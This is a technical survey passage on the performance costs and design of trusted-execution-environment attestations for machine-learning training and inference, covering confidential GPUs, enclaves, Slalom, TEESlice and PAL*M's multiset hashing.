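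The long training times may be due more to the software setup than to SGX. Training VGG11 took 157 milliseconds per image in each epoch, and the accuracy test took 53 milliseconds per image. Training needs about three times as much arithmetic, so that ratio is expected. But when VGG11 processed one image at a time, the calculation took only 5.8 milliseconds. Processing many images in one job should take less time per image, yet the accuracy test took nine times as long. VGG16 and both LSTMs show a similar gap. Poor thread settings or repeated memory allocation could cause it, but the paper doesn't discuss it. A better-tuned enclave could probably train these models much faster.

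Even so, the enclave compares well with cryptographic proof. It took 51 seconds per pass to train a network with three convolution layers, while the zero-knowledge scheme that the group cites took 72 seconds for logistic regression, a far simpler model. The comparison is rough because the datasets and machines differ.

### Training on one confidential GPU

In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) trained six image classifiers on an H100, with and without protection. With 64 images per step, protection lengthened training by 31% on average and by 53% in the worst case. With 1,024 images per step, the average increase fell to 6.7%.

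The number of steps explains most of this difference. The dataset, CIFAR-100, has 50,000 training images, so an epoch takes 782 steps with the small batches and 49 with the large ones. Every step adds fixed delays from kernel submissions and small transfers. But the prover can't always choose the largest batch that fits, because batch size also affects how well a model learns.

Yang and colleagues also tried mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic with numbers stored in fewer bits. With small batches, it made protected training even slower, because converting between number formats adds more small operations. With 1,024 images per step, protected training took 7.8% less time than the baseline. The paper's text describes that baseline as an unprotected run with mixed precision, but its plots use an unprotected run at full precision, which is more plausible. Unprotected training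 could also use mixed precision, so the gain doesn't cancel the overhead of protection.

These overheads may be slightly too high because the group ran the GPU in a developer version of confidential mode to read its performance counters. Asad and Grunseid found that a similar debug mode on the B200 adds a delay.

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on new data, can be much slower on a confidential GPU if the model barely fits in the GPU's memory. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports a throughput loss of up to 36.2% for OPT-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, on a confidential GPU with 80 GB of memory, which means the job takes up to 57% longer. The weights alone take 60 GB at two bytes each, so the software kept moving data between GPU and CPU memory, and each transfer had to be encrypted.

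Chantasantitam and colleagues produced proofs of training for language models on a machine with TDX and one H100. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on a collection of novels and fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The proof of fine-tuning includes hashes of the original model, the new data, the settings and the result, so a company that adapts a public model can prove what it changed without repeating the original training. The group reports overhead below 11% for common operations, again relative to a baseline inside the TEE.

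### Exchanging gradients between GPUs

GPUs usually average their gradients with ring all-reduce. Each of n GPUs divides its gradient into n pieces. The GPUs pass pieces around a ring for n − 1 rounds, adding their own values to the pieces they receive. They then take another n − 1 rounds to distribute the totals. If the links are encrypted, each GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another in every round, so it performs 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations over the 2(n − 1) rounds.

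Training software doesn't wait for the whole gradient. It starts exchanging the first parts while the GPU is still calculating the rest, which normally saves time. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, counted 142 separate exchanges per step for the largest version of GPT-2. On four GPUs this gives

4 × 142 × (4 − 1) = 1,704 cryptographic operations per step.

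NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for this kind of training, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs. On four GPUs, encryption made a training step take 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest GPT-2 model. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger messages reduced that model's slowdown to about threefold. They also tested a method in which each GPU stores only part of the model. With that method, encryption made a step take 21% longer on two GPUs.

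Later measurements on real hardware make the highest of these figures look far too pessimistic. On Blackwell's encrypted links, Verma and Drean measured a bandwidth loss of 11% for large transfers and an added delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per small exchange. At that rate, 142 exchanges add about 2 milliseconds, while the unprotected steps in the emulation took 200 to 800 milliseconds. Lee and colleagues had checked their code against a single real confidential GPU, so the check could not cover the links between GPUs. Their advice to send fewer, larger messages still makes sense because each exchange has a fixed delay.

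### Measurements on eight GPUs

The table shows the published results converted to extra running time. Verma and Drean report throughput losses, which are smaller percentages than the same slowdowns expressed as extra time.

| Source | GPUs | Job | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41-billion-parameter dense model, bfloat16 | 13% |
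| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41-billion-parameter dense model, FP8 | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% |

Asad and Grunseid's main result for training is an overhead of 10 to 13%. They split the dense model with tensor parallelism, in which each GPU computes part of every layer and the GPUs combine their results before the next one. They split the mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parts for each token, by placing different parts on different GPUs and sending the tokens between them.

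The range of 10 to 13% leaves out the run with FP8, a format that stores numbers in one byte. A step took longer with FP8 than with bfloat16, both without protection (14.5 versus 13.95 seconds) and with it (18.0 versus 15.8 seconds). Protection also slowed FP8 more. Asad and Grunseid argue that this is because FP8 shortens the calculation, so communication takes up a larger share of each step, but their times don't support this and something else must explain the difference. Their advice to use bfloat16 still fits the measurements.

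They attribute the whole overhead to encrypted communication between GPUs, but they don't publish a breakdown of the step. For the dense model in bfloat16, protection added 1.85 seconds to a 14-second step. Their separate test on four GPUs implied that protection reduces the speed of exchanges by up to 16%, which would make them take 19% longer. At that rate, exchanges would have to occupy nearly 10 of the original 14 seconds to account for the whole delay. That is a large share, though possible with tensor parallelism. Exchanges among eight GPUs may slow down more than those among four, or kernel submissions may add some of the delay.

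The H200 doesn't encrypt its links to other GPUs, yet full fine-tuning on it still took 22% longer, which suggests a second cause. Verma and Drean point to the fixed delays around each step, such as those from launching kernels and coordinating the GPUs.

Fixed delays would also explain the results for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This reduces the calculation in each step, but the CPU still has to launch and coordinate much of the same work, so the delays take up a larger share of the time. LoRA is still attractive because it needs much less memory, but a buyer should expect a higher percentage overhead from protection.

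Verma and Drean made one run in each mode, so small differences between their results may be noise. The gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA is more credible because it is large and appears on both types of GPU. The two studies used different models and training software, and neither shows which difference caused the lower overheads on the B200.

### Training across several machines

Machines training a model together must send gradients over a network, and in confidential mode the gradients must pass through the CPUs at both ends. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPUs to become the main bottleneck, though they didn't measure it. Asad and Grunseid didn't test transfers between machines.

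A rough estimate is possible from the speeds that Chrapek and colleagues cite for H100 machines, 3 GB per second with protection and 40 GB per second without it. A 7-billion-parameter model has 14 GB of gradients at two bytes each. In a ring of many machines, each one sends nearly twice that amount, or 28 GB, per step. This takes

28 / 3 = 9.3 seconds with protection, and 28 / 40 = 0.7 seconds without it.

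If the calculation takes 10 seconds and the exchange starts only after it finishes, protection lengthens the step by 80%, from 10.7 to 19.3 seconds. Running the two at the same time would reduce the delay, if confidential mode allows it.

The machines could also exchange gradients less often. If each one processed ten batches and added up the gradients before sending them, the calculation would take 100 seconds per exchange and the overhead would fall to about 9%. Each update would then use a batch ten times as large, which may require different training settings. This doesn't help with tensor parallelism across machines, because the GPUs need one another's results in every layer.

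Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP, the standard for direct device access, to remove the detour through the CPUs once both the GPU and the network card support it.

### A training run of 30 days

Suppose a model takes 30 days to train on eight ordinary B200 GPUs. At an overhead of 10 to 13%, protection adds

30 × 0.10 = 3 days to 30 × 0.13 = 3.9 days.

At the 22 to 27% that Verma and Drean measured for full fine-tuning, it would add about 7 to 8 days.

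Startup adds little time to a 30-day training run. The longest average startup that Duddu and colleagues measured for Laminator was 93 seconds, or 0.004% of 30 days. A final quote took a few hundredths of a second in their later tests. A GPU machine has different startup steps, but even ten minutes would be only 0.02% of the run.

A run this long may fail and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. If it restarted once a day and lost ten minutes each time, it would lose five hours in total, or 0.7% of the run. The prover would also need an attestation for each part of the run, with hashes of the checkpoints where that part began and ended. Otherwise the prover could replace the model between two parts, and the final quote would not reveal this.

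For a small model, startup can take longer than training. In the first version of Laminator, startup took 71 seconds and training the Census network took 36 seconds.

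## Which model architectures can run inside?

A TEE runs ordinary machine code, so it excludes no model architecture in principle. The practical limits are memory, software support, the processor's instructions and the links between chips. Cryptographic proofs are more restrictive. Duddu and colleagues point out that a zero-knowledge scheme supports only operations compatible with it, which makes it difficult to handle nonlinear activation functions, the steps between a network's matrix multiplications.

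### Models that researchers have run in a TEE

The table lists models that ran entirely inside a TEE. The tests of eight image classifiers come from *InferONNX* (Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis, 2025), which describes a system for enclaves with very little memory.

| Architecture | Size | Platform | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptrons | 12,290 and 308,482 parameters | SGX with Gramine | Duddu and colleagues |
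| Convolutional network with three convolution layers | not reported | SGX with Gramine | Laminator, first version |
| VGG11 | 9.2 million parameters | SGX with Gramine | Duddu and colleagues |
| VGG16 | 14.7 million parameters | SGX with Gramine | Duddu and colleagues |
| LSTMs | 0.92 and 1.97 million parameters | SGX with Gramine | Duddu and colleagues |
| Eight image classifiers, from SqueezeNet to EfficientNet V2 | 4.8 to 451 MB | first-generation SGX | Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis |
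| Dense transformers (Llama 2) | 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters | SGX and TDX | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Dense transformer (Qwen2.5) | 72 billion parameters | one B200 | Asad and Grunseid |
| Mamba hybrid (Nemotron) | 120 billion parameters | one B200 | Asad and Grunseid |
| Mixture of experts (MiniMax-M2.7) | 229 billion parameters, 6 billion active | 4 or 8 B200s | Asad and Grunseid |
| Mixture of experts (Qwen3.5) | 397 billion parameters, 17 billion active | 8 B200s | Asad and Grunseid |

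A perceptron is a simple network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. A Mamba hybrid combines attention with layers that summarise earlier tokens in a fixed-size state. In a mixture of experts, the active parameters are those the model uses for a single token.

The CODASPY version of Laminator trained VGG11 and VGG16, which have more layers than AlexNet. It once calls the larger network VGG13, but the network's 14.7 million parameters fit VGG16. The first version cites AlexNet as evidence that TEEs can train complex architectures, but its tables contain only the small convolutional network and a perceptron. This gap matters little now that there are VGG results.

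### Memory

A model's size on disk doesn't reliably predict the memory it needs, because the program must also hold its libraries and the results passed between layers. PyTorch alone takes about 760 MB and TensorFlow 1.3 GB, according to Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis. Their enclave had about 100 MB of usable memory, and their software took up 59 MB of it, so they divided each classifier into pieces that fitted into the rest. DenseNet121, a 31 MB model, needed 31 pieces, while the 170 MB ResNet101 needed only 25, probably because DenseNet's layers reuse the outputs of many earlier layers.

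Current server enclaves and confidential VMs can hold far larger models, so memory is now a constraint mainly on GPUs. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, and confidential mode reserves only 0.7 GB. How many GPUs a model needs depends on its number format. At four bits per parameter, Nemotron's weights take about 60 GB and fit on one GPU. Qwen3.5-397B uses eight bits per parameter, so its weights take about 397 GB and need at least three GPUs.

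A mixture-of-experts model needs less computation per token, but not less memory. MiniMax uses only 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them should stay on the GPU. If the GPU had to fetch the active parameters from the CPU's memory, it would transfer about 3 GB per token at four bits per parameter. This would take 0.3 seconds at the 10 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for large encrypted transfers, which is why they advise against keeping experts in the CPU's memory.

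### Software and instructions

Enclaves restrict software more than confidential VMs do. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX, especially for complex workloads. A TDX machine runs standard Linux, so they could use DeepSpeed, a library for running models across several processors, and a document search combining a database with language models. In an enclave, a system with many cooperating programs is more likely to need a function that Gramine supports poorly.

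InferONNX avoids large frameworks by using Tract, a 46 MB program that reads models in the ONNX format. An ONNX file describes a model as a series of standard operations, and Tract has a function for each operation it supports. A new architecture that uses an unsupported operation won't run until somebody adds a function for it. Because the file can only use Tract's functions, the model's owner can't put arbitrary code in it, which reduces the risk to a client who sends the model private data.

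On GPUs, an architecture may run but need different kernels. Confidential mode on the B200 blocks multicast, which lets a GPU send the same data to several others at once. One of the combined kernels that speed up multi-GPU models depends on multicast, so Asad and Grunseid adapted the serving software to run that kernel without it.

Missing processor instructions can make a model too slow to be useful. In tests by Chrapek and colleagues, 8-bit models under TDX without AMX took up to 18 times as long per token as in an ordinary VM with AMX, mostly because the software had no efficient 8-bit code for older instructions. With small batches, bfloat16 models lost little speed when AMX was missing, so bfloat16 is the better choice on processors without it.

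### Links between chips

Chrapek and colleagues estimate that a single H100 can hold a model with about 30 billion parameters. A larger model needs several H100s, and the NVLink connections between them are unencrypted. The owner must either accept that someone with physical access could read the traffic or route it through the CPUs, which is much slower.

Suppose two H100s in separate confidential VMs share Llama 2 70B by tensor parallelism. The model has 80 layers, and the GPUs have to combine their results twice per layer. Each result contains 8,192 numbers per token at two bytes each, so each GPU sends

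80 × 2 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 2.6 MB per token.

A prompt of 4,000 tokens requires exchanging 10.5 GB of data. This would take 3.5 seconds between confidential H100 machines, which can exchange 3 GB per second, compared with 0.26 seconds between ordinary ones at 40 GB per second. During decoding, the data for one token take only about 0.9 milliseconds to send, but each of the 160 exchanges also adds a fixed delay.

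### Splitting a model across GPUs

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink, so a large model can be fast and protected. The overhead still depends on how the operator divides the model. Asad and Grunseid compared two mixture-of-experts models on inputs of increasing length, with 32 simultaneous requests and answers of 256 tokens. Both models had their experts spread over the GPUs. MiniMax ran on four GPUs, with its attention layers split across pairs of them. Qwen3.5 ran on eight GPUs, each of which held all the attention weights and handled attention for its own share of the requests.

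The extra times in the table are how much longer the protected machine needed to produce 32 answers, or 8,192 tokens. They are calculated from the published throughputs, assuming that those count output tokens.

| Input length | MiniMax, attention split: loss of throughput | Extra time | Qwen3.5, attention not split: loss of throughput | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k tokens | 9.0% | 0.7 s | 11.1% | 1.2 s |
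| 8k tokens | 12.6% | 1.3 s | 8.3% | 1.1 s |
| 16k tokens | 11.4% | 1.5 s | 2.2% | 0.5 s |
| 32k tokens | 14.5% | 3.1 s | 1.9% | 0.8 s |

With MiniMax, the paired GPUs had to add up their partial results after attention in every layer. The data they exchanged grew with the number of tokens, and so did the extra time. With Qwen3.5, each GPU finished its own attention calculations, so there were no partial results to add up. The extra time stayed at around a second or less while the unprotected running time rose from 9 to 42 seconds, so the percentage overhead became much smaller.

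Qwen3.5 still had to send tokens to the GPUs that held the right experts, and longer inputs increase this traffic too. Since the extra time didn't rise, encrypting the expert traffic seems to have added little. The comparison would be stronger if the same model had run both ways, because the models also differed in size and number format. Asad and Grunseid also report that single runs in a related test varied by about two percentage points.

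The choice matters most for long inputs with short answers, such as sorting legal documents into categories. In another test, MiniMax ran on eight GPUs, with its attention split across all of them, and generated 2,048-token answers from 32k-token inputs. Protection caused no measurable loss, probably because the answers were longer and the delay from reading the prompt was therefore a small share of the total time.

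Keeping attention whole requires more memory, because every GPU needs a copy of the attention weights. A dense model has no experts to spread across GPUs, so if it is too large for one GPU, the operator has to divide its layers another way. With pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its result to the next GPU. Asad and Grunseid expect this to add almost no overhead but did not test it.

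Using fewer GPUs also reduces traffic, which is why MiniMax lost a smaller percentage of its throughput on four GPUs than on eight. In that test, four GPUs reached 94% of the throughput of eight, so an operator with eight GPUs would probably do better to run two copies of the model, each on four GPUs.

### Sending the heavy work to an ordinary GPU

Before confidential GPUs existed, researchers looked for ways to combine a small enclave with a fast but untrusted GPU. Most of a neural network's running time goes to linear layers, which multiply an input by a matrix of weights. In VGG16, nonlinear steps account for about 1.5% of the computation. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) keeps the nonlinear steps in an SGX enclave and sends the linear layers to an ordinary GPU. The machine's operator could make the GPU return false results, so the enclave checks each one.

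The check uses Freivalds' algorithm, published in 1977. Suppose the GPU returns a matrix C as the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The enclave picks a random vector s and tests whether

Cs = A(Bs).

This check takes 3n² multiplications, while computing the product in the usual way takes n³. For n = 2,048, that is 12.6 million instead of 8.6 billion. A correct result always passes, and a wrong one passes only if the error cancels out when multiplied by the random vector. With Slalom's settings, a wrong result for a 50-layer network has less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of passing every check.

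In the enclave, checking was only 4 to 8 times as fast as multiplying for matrices up to that size, probably because the enclave still had to read all three matrices. Tramèr and Boneh reduced this work by calculating part of the check in advance. The weights W don't change during inference, so the enclave can calculate Ws once, keep s secret and reuse both. For each input x and result y, it only needs to test whether y · s = x · (Ws). This precomputation reduced the memory needed for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB.

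Slalom can also hide the client's input from the GPU. The enclave adds a random number r to each input value and later subtracts the effect of r from the result. If a layer multiplies by 3, the input is 5 and r is 100, the GPU receives 105 and returns 315. The enclave has already calculated 3 × 100 = 300, so it subtracts 300 and gets 15. Slalom uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so the numbers the GPU receives look random. Each r can be used only once, so the enclave needs new random values for every input.

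Slalom raised throughput by 6 to 20 times with checking alone and by 4 to 11 times when it also hid the inputs. The baseline was a single-threaded enclave on a desktop processor with 128 MB of protected memory. That enclave was at least 50 times slower than an unprotected GPU, so even Slalom's best result stayed well below normal GPU speed. MobileNet gained less than VGG16 because it does little arithmetic per layer, so checking a layer saved less work.

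The GPU needs the weights in readable form, so Slalom can't keep a model secret from the machine's operator. It also rounds weights and inputs to whole numbers, which reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%. Training remained unsolved because the weights change after every batch, which makes the values prepared in advance useless.

These drawbacks are less serious for accuracy attestation. The prover already has the weights and usually the test data, so the enclave doesn't need to hide anything from the GPU and can use the faster version. The enclave would have to hash the weights when it prepares the checks. The accuracy result would apply to the rounded model, so the prover would have to use that model for customers too. Language models would be harder to support. Attention multiplies two sets of intermediate results that change with every input, so the enclave couldn't prepare checks for these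 multiplications in advance.

### Keeping only the private part inside

A company that installs a model on customers' devices may want to hide the weights from those customers. Several earlier systems placed the layers or weights that seemed most sensitive in the TEE and left the rest on the GPU. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five such methods against an attacker who could download public models similar to the private one.

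The methods gave little protection. An attacker with all the weights could build a copy 4.57 times as accurate as one built only from the model's answers. With the partly protected models, the copies were still 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate. Owners usually start from a public model and train it on private data, which changes weights throughout the network, so the weights left outside the TEE reveal much of what the model learned. The four methods with an adjustable share would have needed to run, on average, 82 to 97% of the computation in the TEE to match the protection of a fully enclosed model.

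TEESlice divides the model before training it, an idea that first appeared in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023). The GPU runs a public model that is never trained on private data. The owner trains small additional parts, called slices, and keeps them in the TEE. The training program starts with many slices and repeatedly removes the least important ones while accuracy stays above 99% of the original model's. As in Slalom, the TEE disguises the data it sends to the GPU and checks the results.

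On average, 3.44% of the computation stayed in the TEE, with a range from 0.27% for one version of VGG19 to 12.48% for AlexNet. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that a TEE computes about 30 times more slowly than a GPU. If a fraction f of the work stays inside and the two parts run one after the other, the job takes

30f + (1 − f)

times as long as it would entirely on the GPU. This gives 2.0 for the average and 4.6 for AlexNet, compared with 30 for a fully enclosed model. The estimate leaves out data transfer and the checks.

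The method needs a suitable public model and a new training run, so it can't protect a finished model as it stands. For language models, Li and colleagues use LoRA, which keeps the private training in a small set of added weights. Their threat model excludes side channels, and an attacker can still learn from the model's answers.

Duddu and colleagues consider Slalom and TEESlice slower than a confidential GPU because both add cryptography and data transfer. TEESlice is still useful on devices with consumer GPUs, which have no TEE. In June 2024, an H100, which has a TEE, cost about $30,000, while a consumer GeForce RTX 4090 cost less than $2,000.

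### Loading a model in pieces

InferONNX keeps the whole computation inside an enclave but loads only part of the model at a time. It stores the model on disk as encrypted pieces. For each request, the enclave loads, decrypts and runs the pieces in order, passing the output of each to the next. EfficientNet V2, the largest classifier tested, needed 77 pieces.

Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis report a maximum slowdown of 3.65 times for a whole model already in memory, but this figure doesn't cover models loaded in pieces. The table gives times for EfficientNet V2. The enclave times are estimates based on the reported slowdowns and on the assumption that the largest penalty for loading from disk applies to this model.

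| How EfficientNet V2 runs | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Outside SGX, already in memory | 1.3 s |
| Outside SGX, loaded from disk | 1.8 s |
| In an enclave, whole model already in memory | about 4.6 s |
| In an enclave, whole model loaded from disk | about 28 s |
| In an enclave, loaded from disk in pieces | about 7 s |

Loading a model in pieces is about four times as fast as loading the whole model for every request. But if the same model answers many requests, keeping it in memory is faster still, even though the processor has to move pages in and out of the enclave. The two smallest classifiers gained almost nothing from being split.

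The method works less well if a single operation is too large for the enclave or if later pieces need many earlier results. InferONNX also serves only one client at a time. It suits small models on old processors, especially when a service has more models than fit in memory. The old processors protect better against physical attacks, which is another reason to use them when the prover owns the machine.

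Language models are a poor fit because they use all their layers for every token. With Llama 2 7B, the enclave would have to read 14 GB of weights from disk for each token, which would take 2.8 seconds at 5 GB per second, not counting decryption.

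## What does one attestation cost to produce and check?

Producing a quote takes a few hundredths of a second on a CPU and about a second when the prover also attests a GPU. Hashing a large model or dataset takes much longer, often several minutes. One TDX quote took about 14 milliseconds to verify, but verification takes longer if the verifier first has to fetch certificates over a network.

### From the enclave to the verifier

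An enclave can't sign a quote itself, so it first gets a local report from the processor, containing the enclave's measurement and the short data field. The processor adds a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that depends on a secret key. Only code on the same processor can check this MAC, so a verifier elsewhere can't use the report.

The enclave therefore passes the report to the quoting enclave, a signing program from Intel on the same machine. The quoting enclave checks the MAC and replaces it with a digital signature, according to *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (2022). The untrusted operating system carries the report between the two enclaves, but any change it made would invalidate the MAC. A TDX machine works in much the same way and also uses an SGX enclave to sign its quotes.

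The quoting enclave signs with an attestation key that it creates when the operator sets up the machine. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential VMs in public clouds, explains that another Intel enclave certifies this key with a second key, for which Intel has issued a certificate. The quote includes the certificates for both keys. The setup happens once and adds no time to each quote.

The verifier first follows the signatures from the quote back to Intel's root key. It then needs collateral from Intel, which *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) lists. This includes revocation lists, which show which keys Intel no longer trusts, so the verifier can reject a quote signed with a stolen key. Other signed records describe the state of the platform's firmware and the current version of the quoting enclave. Finally, the verifier checks the enclave's measurement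 and the data field.

A quote isn't addressed to a particular verifier, so anyone with Intel's root key can check it, as *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) points out.

### What a GPU adds

A confidential VM with a GPU needs a second report, from the GPU. The VM sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that number and measurements of its firmware and settings. The GPU derives the signing key when it boots, and a permanent key inside the chip certifies it. NVIDIA's certificates authenticate the permanent key.

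*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, describes the check step by step. The verifier sends several requests to an NVIDIA service to find out whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. After checking the signature on the report, it reads the GPU's driver and firmware versions and downloads a reference file for each. It also checks each reference file's own certificate chain. It then compares the measurements in the report with the reference values.

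The verifier also has to check that the two reports belong together. Otherwise, a prover could combine a report from a genuine confidential VM with one from a GPU in another machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the GPU's report into the data field of the TDX quote, so one signature covers both. This works only if the verifier has approved the software in the VM, because that software fills in the field.

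### Signing takes the same time for any model

Producing a quote took 5 to 7 milliseconds in most runs of Laminator's first version. One job averaged 35 milliseconds with a spread of 71 milliseconds, so one or two slow runs probably raised the average. In the CODASPY version, Duddu and colleagues measured 15 to 32 milliseconds. The reason for the increase is unclear. The size of the models or datasets didn't cause it, because the quoting enclave signs a short report whether the model has 12,000 parameters or 15 million.

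Attesting a GPU as well takes much longer. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured 0.7 to 1.6 seconds for the TDX quote and the GPU's evidence together in tests of PAL\*M, the framework for language models. Most of that time probably comes from the GPU. Their processor was the same model as in the CODASPY tests of Laminator, so the CPU's quote should still take only a few hundredths of a second. Part of the time may be network delay, because their software uses an NVIDIA online service to check the GPU's evidence.

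### Hashing takes longer as the data grow

Before the hardware can sign anything about a model or dataset, the program has to hash it, which means reading every byte. The table shows how long this took in Laminator and PAL\*M. The last column gives the calculated time for a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, if hashing ran at the same speed.

| Data | Size | Hashing time | Speed | 140 GB at this speed |
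|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 2 MB | 5.9 ms | 340 MB/s | 7 min |
| Photographs of faces | 100 MB | 1.10 s | 91 MB/s | 26 min |
| Film reviews | 49.5 MB | 96 ms | 510 MB/s | 4.5 min |
| VGG16, read from a file | 59 MB | 97 ms | 610 MB/s | 3.8 min |
| VGG16, after training | 59 MB | 227 ms | 260 MB/s | 9 min |
| VGG11, after training | 37 MB | 25 ms | 1,490 MB/s | 1.6 min |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 GB | 27 s | 550 MB/s | 4.2 min |

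The Llama result is the best guide to a 140 GB model, because the other files are so small that fixed delays can distort their measured speeds. The photographs took unusually long to process for their size. If the group stored them as thousands of separate files, opening each one from inside the enclave would explain much of the delay.

Hashing would take about four minutes, far longer than the 14 to 40 seconds it takes to copy the weights to a GPU over the encrypted link, and could be the longest step in starting a service with a large model. PAL\*M uses the common hash function SHA-256, which processes a file from beginning to end, so hashing a single file uses only one processor core. A program could instead divide the file into pieces, hash them on separate cores and then hash the list of results. With 16 cores at 550 MB per second each, 140 GB would take 16 seconds. Reading the file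 from storage at 5 GB per second takes 28 seconds, so reading would then take longer than hashing. This method gives a different value from an ordinary hash of the file, so the verifier would need a reference hash computed from the same pieces.

### Distribution and accuracy attestations in Laminator

The table shows the overhead of Laminator's distribution and accuracy attestations, again relative to the same job already running inside SGX.

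| Attestation | Job without attestation | Hashing | Signing | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution, Census | 10.0 s | 7 ms | 30 ms | 0.36% |
| Distribution, faces | 54.3 s | 1.10 s | 31 ms | 2.05% |
| Accuracy, small Census network | 9.7 s | 7 ms | 27 ms | 0.35% |
| Accuracy, VGG11 on faces | 11.4 min | 1.15 s | 26 ms | 0.17% |
| Accuracy, VGG16 on faces | 22.3 min | 1.24 s | 22 ms | 0.19% |
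| Accuracy, smaller LSTM on film reviews | 55 min | 0.10 s | 23 ms | 0.00% |

The figure for VGG16 seems to be a slip, since the times in the same row give 0.09%.

Signing takes most of the added time for the small Census dataset, and hashing takes most of it for the photographs. Both take little time compared with the job itself, partly because the jobs were slow. In the Census distribution job, preparing the data took 9.9 seconds and counting the records took 4 to 73 milliseconds, depending on the attribute. Hashing and signing together took 36 milliseconds. In Laminator's first version, the program read and prepared the Census data in about a third of a second. At that speed, the same 36 milliseconds would be an overhead of about 10%.

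The accuracy results are less sensitive to this problem. At the faster speed measured for single images, VGG11's accuracy test would have taken about two minutes and the overhead would have been 0.9%, which is five times the reported figure but still small.

Attestation's percentage overhead is much higher when the prover attests every inference separately, because a small model takes less time to produce an answer than the prover takes to produce a signature.

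### Hashing a dataset that stays on disk

Laminator keeps a hashed copy of each file in protected memory, but the largest training sets don't fit there. The Pile, a collection of text for training language models, is more than 800 GB, while the confidential VM in the PAL\*M tests had 128 GB of memory. Training software usually leaves such a dataset on disk and reads records as it needs them, so the prover could change a record after the program had hashed the file.

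PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when the program reads it. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash depends on the order. Two honest runs on the same data would give different hashes, so the verifier would have no fixed value to compare them with.

Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this with a multiset hash, which gives the same value for the same records in any order. The program turns each record b into a large number h(b) and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime:

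MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^m(b),

where M is the collection of records and m(b) is the number of times b appears in it. Suppose three records have the values 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 11. Their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 in whatever order the program multiplies them. If the prover replaces the 7 with an 8, the product is 120 and the remainder is 10. A prime this small would make cheating easy, because many other products also leave a remainder of 6. The prototype uses a prime of 2,048 bits.

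A dishonest host could still return the right records in the wrong order without changing the product of their hashes. The order of the training data can affect a model, for example its fairness, so PAL\*M joins each record to its position in the dataset before hashing it. If the program requests record 5 and the host returns record 9, the program hashes record 9 with the number 5, and the product changes.

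The verifier may know a dataset only by its ordinary hash, perhaps because a certifier published that hash. PAL\*M can produce a separate attestation that it computed the ordinary hash and its own kind of hash from the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from novels. At that rate, the full collection of 74 million records would take about 9.4 hours, but the prover has to do it only once.

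The method requires the program to read every record exactly once. For a job that uses only part of a dataset, the group suggests a Merkle tree, which arranges hashes in layers so that a program can check one record without reading the others. With 74 million records, each check would take about 27 hashes.

The group also used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol, and found no way for a dishonest host to forge an attestation. The analysis treats the confidential VM and its GPU as one trusted unit, so it doesn't test whether the host could switch to another GPU. It also doesn't test whether the code that measures the model is free of bugs.

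### PAL\*M's overhead for language models

The baseline for PAL\*M is the same job in a TDX machine with a confidential H100 but without hashing or attestation. The table gives the extra time as a percentage of this baseline, while the paper gives it as a percentage of the running time with hashing and attestation included.

| Job | Dataset in memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of an attribute, BookCorpus | 0.02% | 74% |
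| Preprocessing, 1/100 of BookCorpus | 0.4% | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a translation test | 0.4% | 0.5% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The translation test has about 3,000 sentences, and each takes the model far longer than a multiple-choice question.

The multiset hash accounts for most of the difference between the two columns. It takes 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the program does with the record afterwards. This is a large addition to calculating the distribution, which takes only 3.75 milliseconds per record, but a small one to training GPT-2 (43 milliseconds) or fine-tuning Llama (311 milliseconds).

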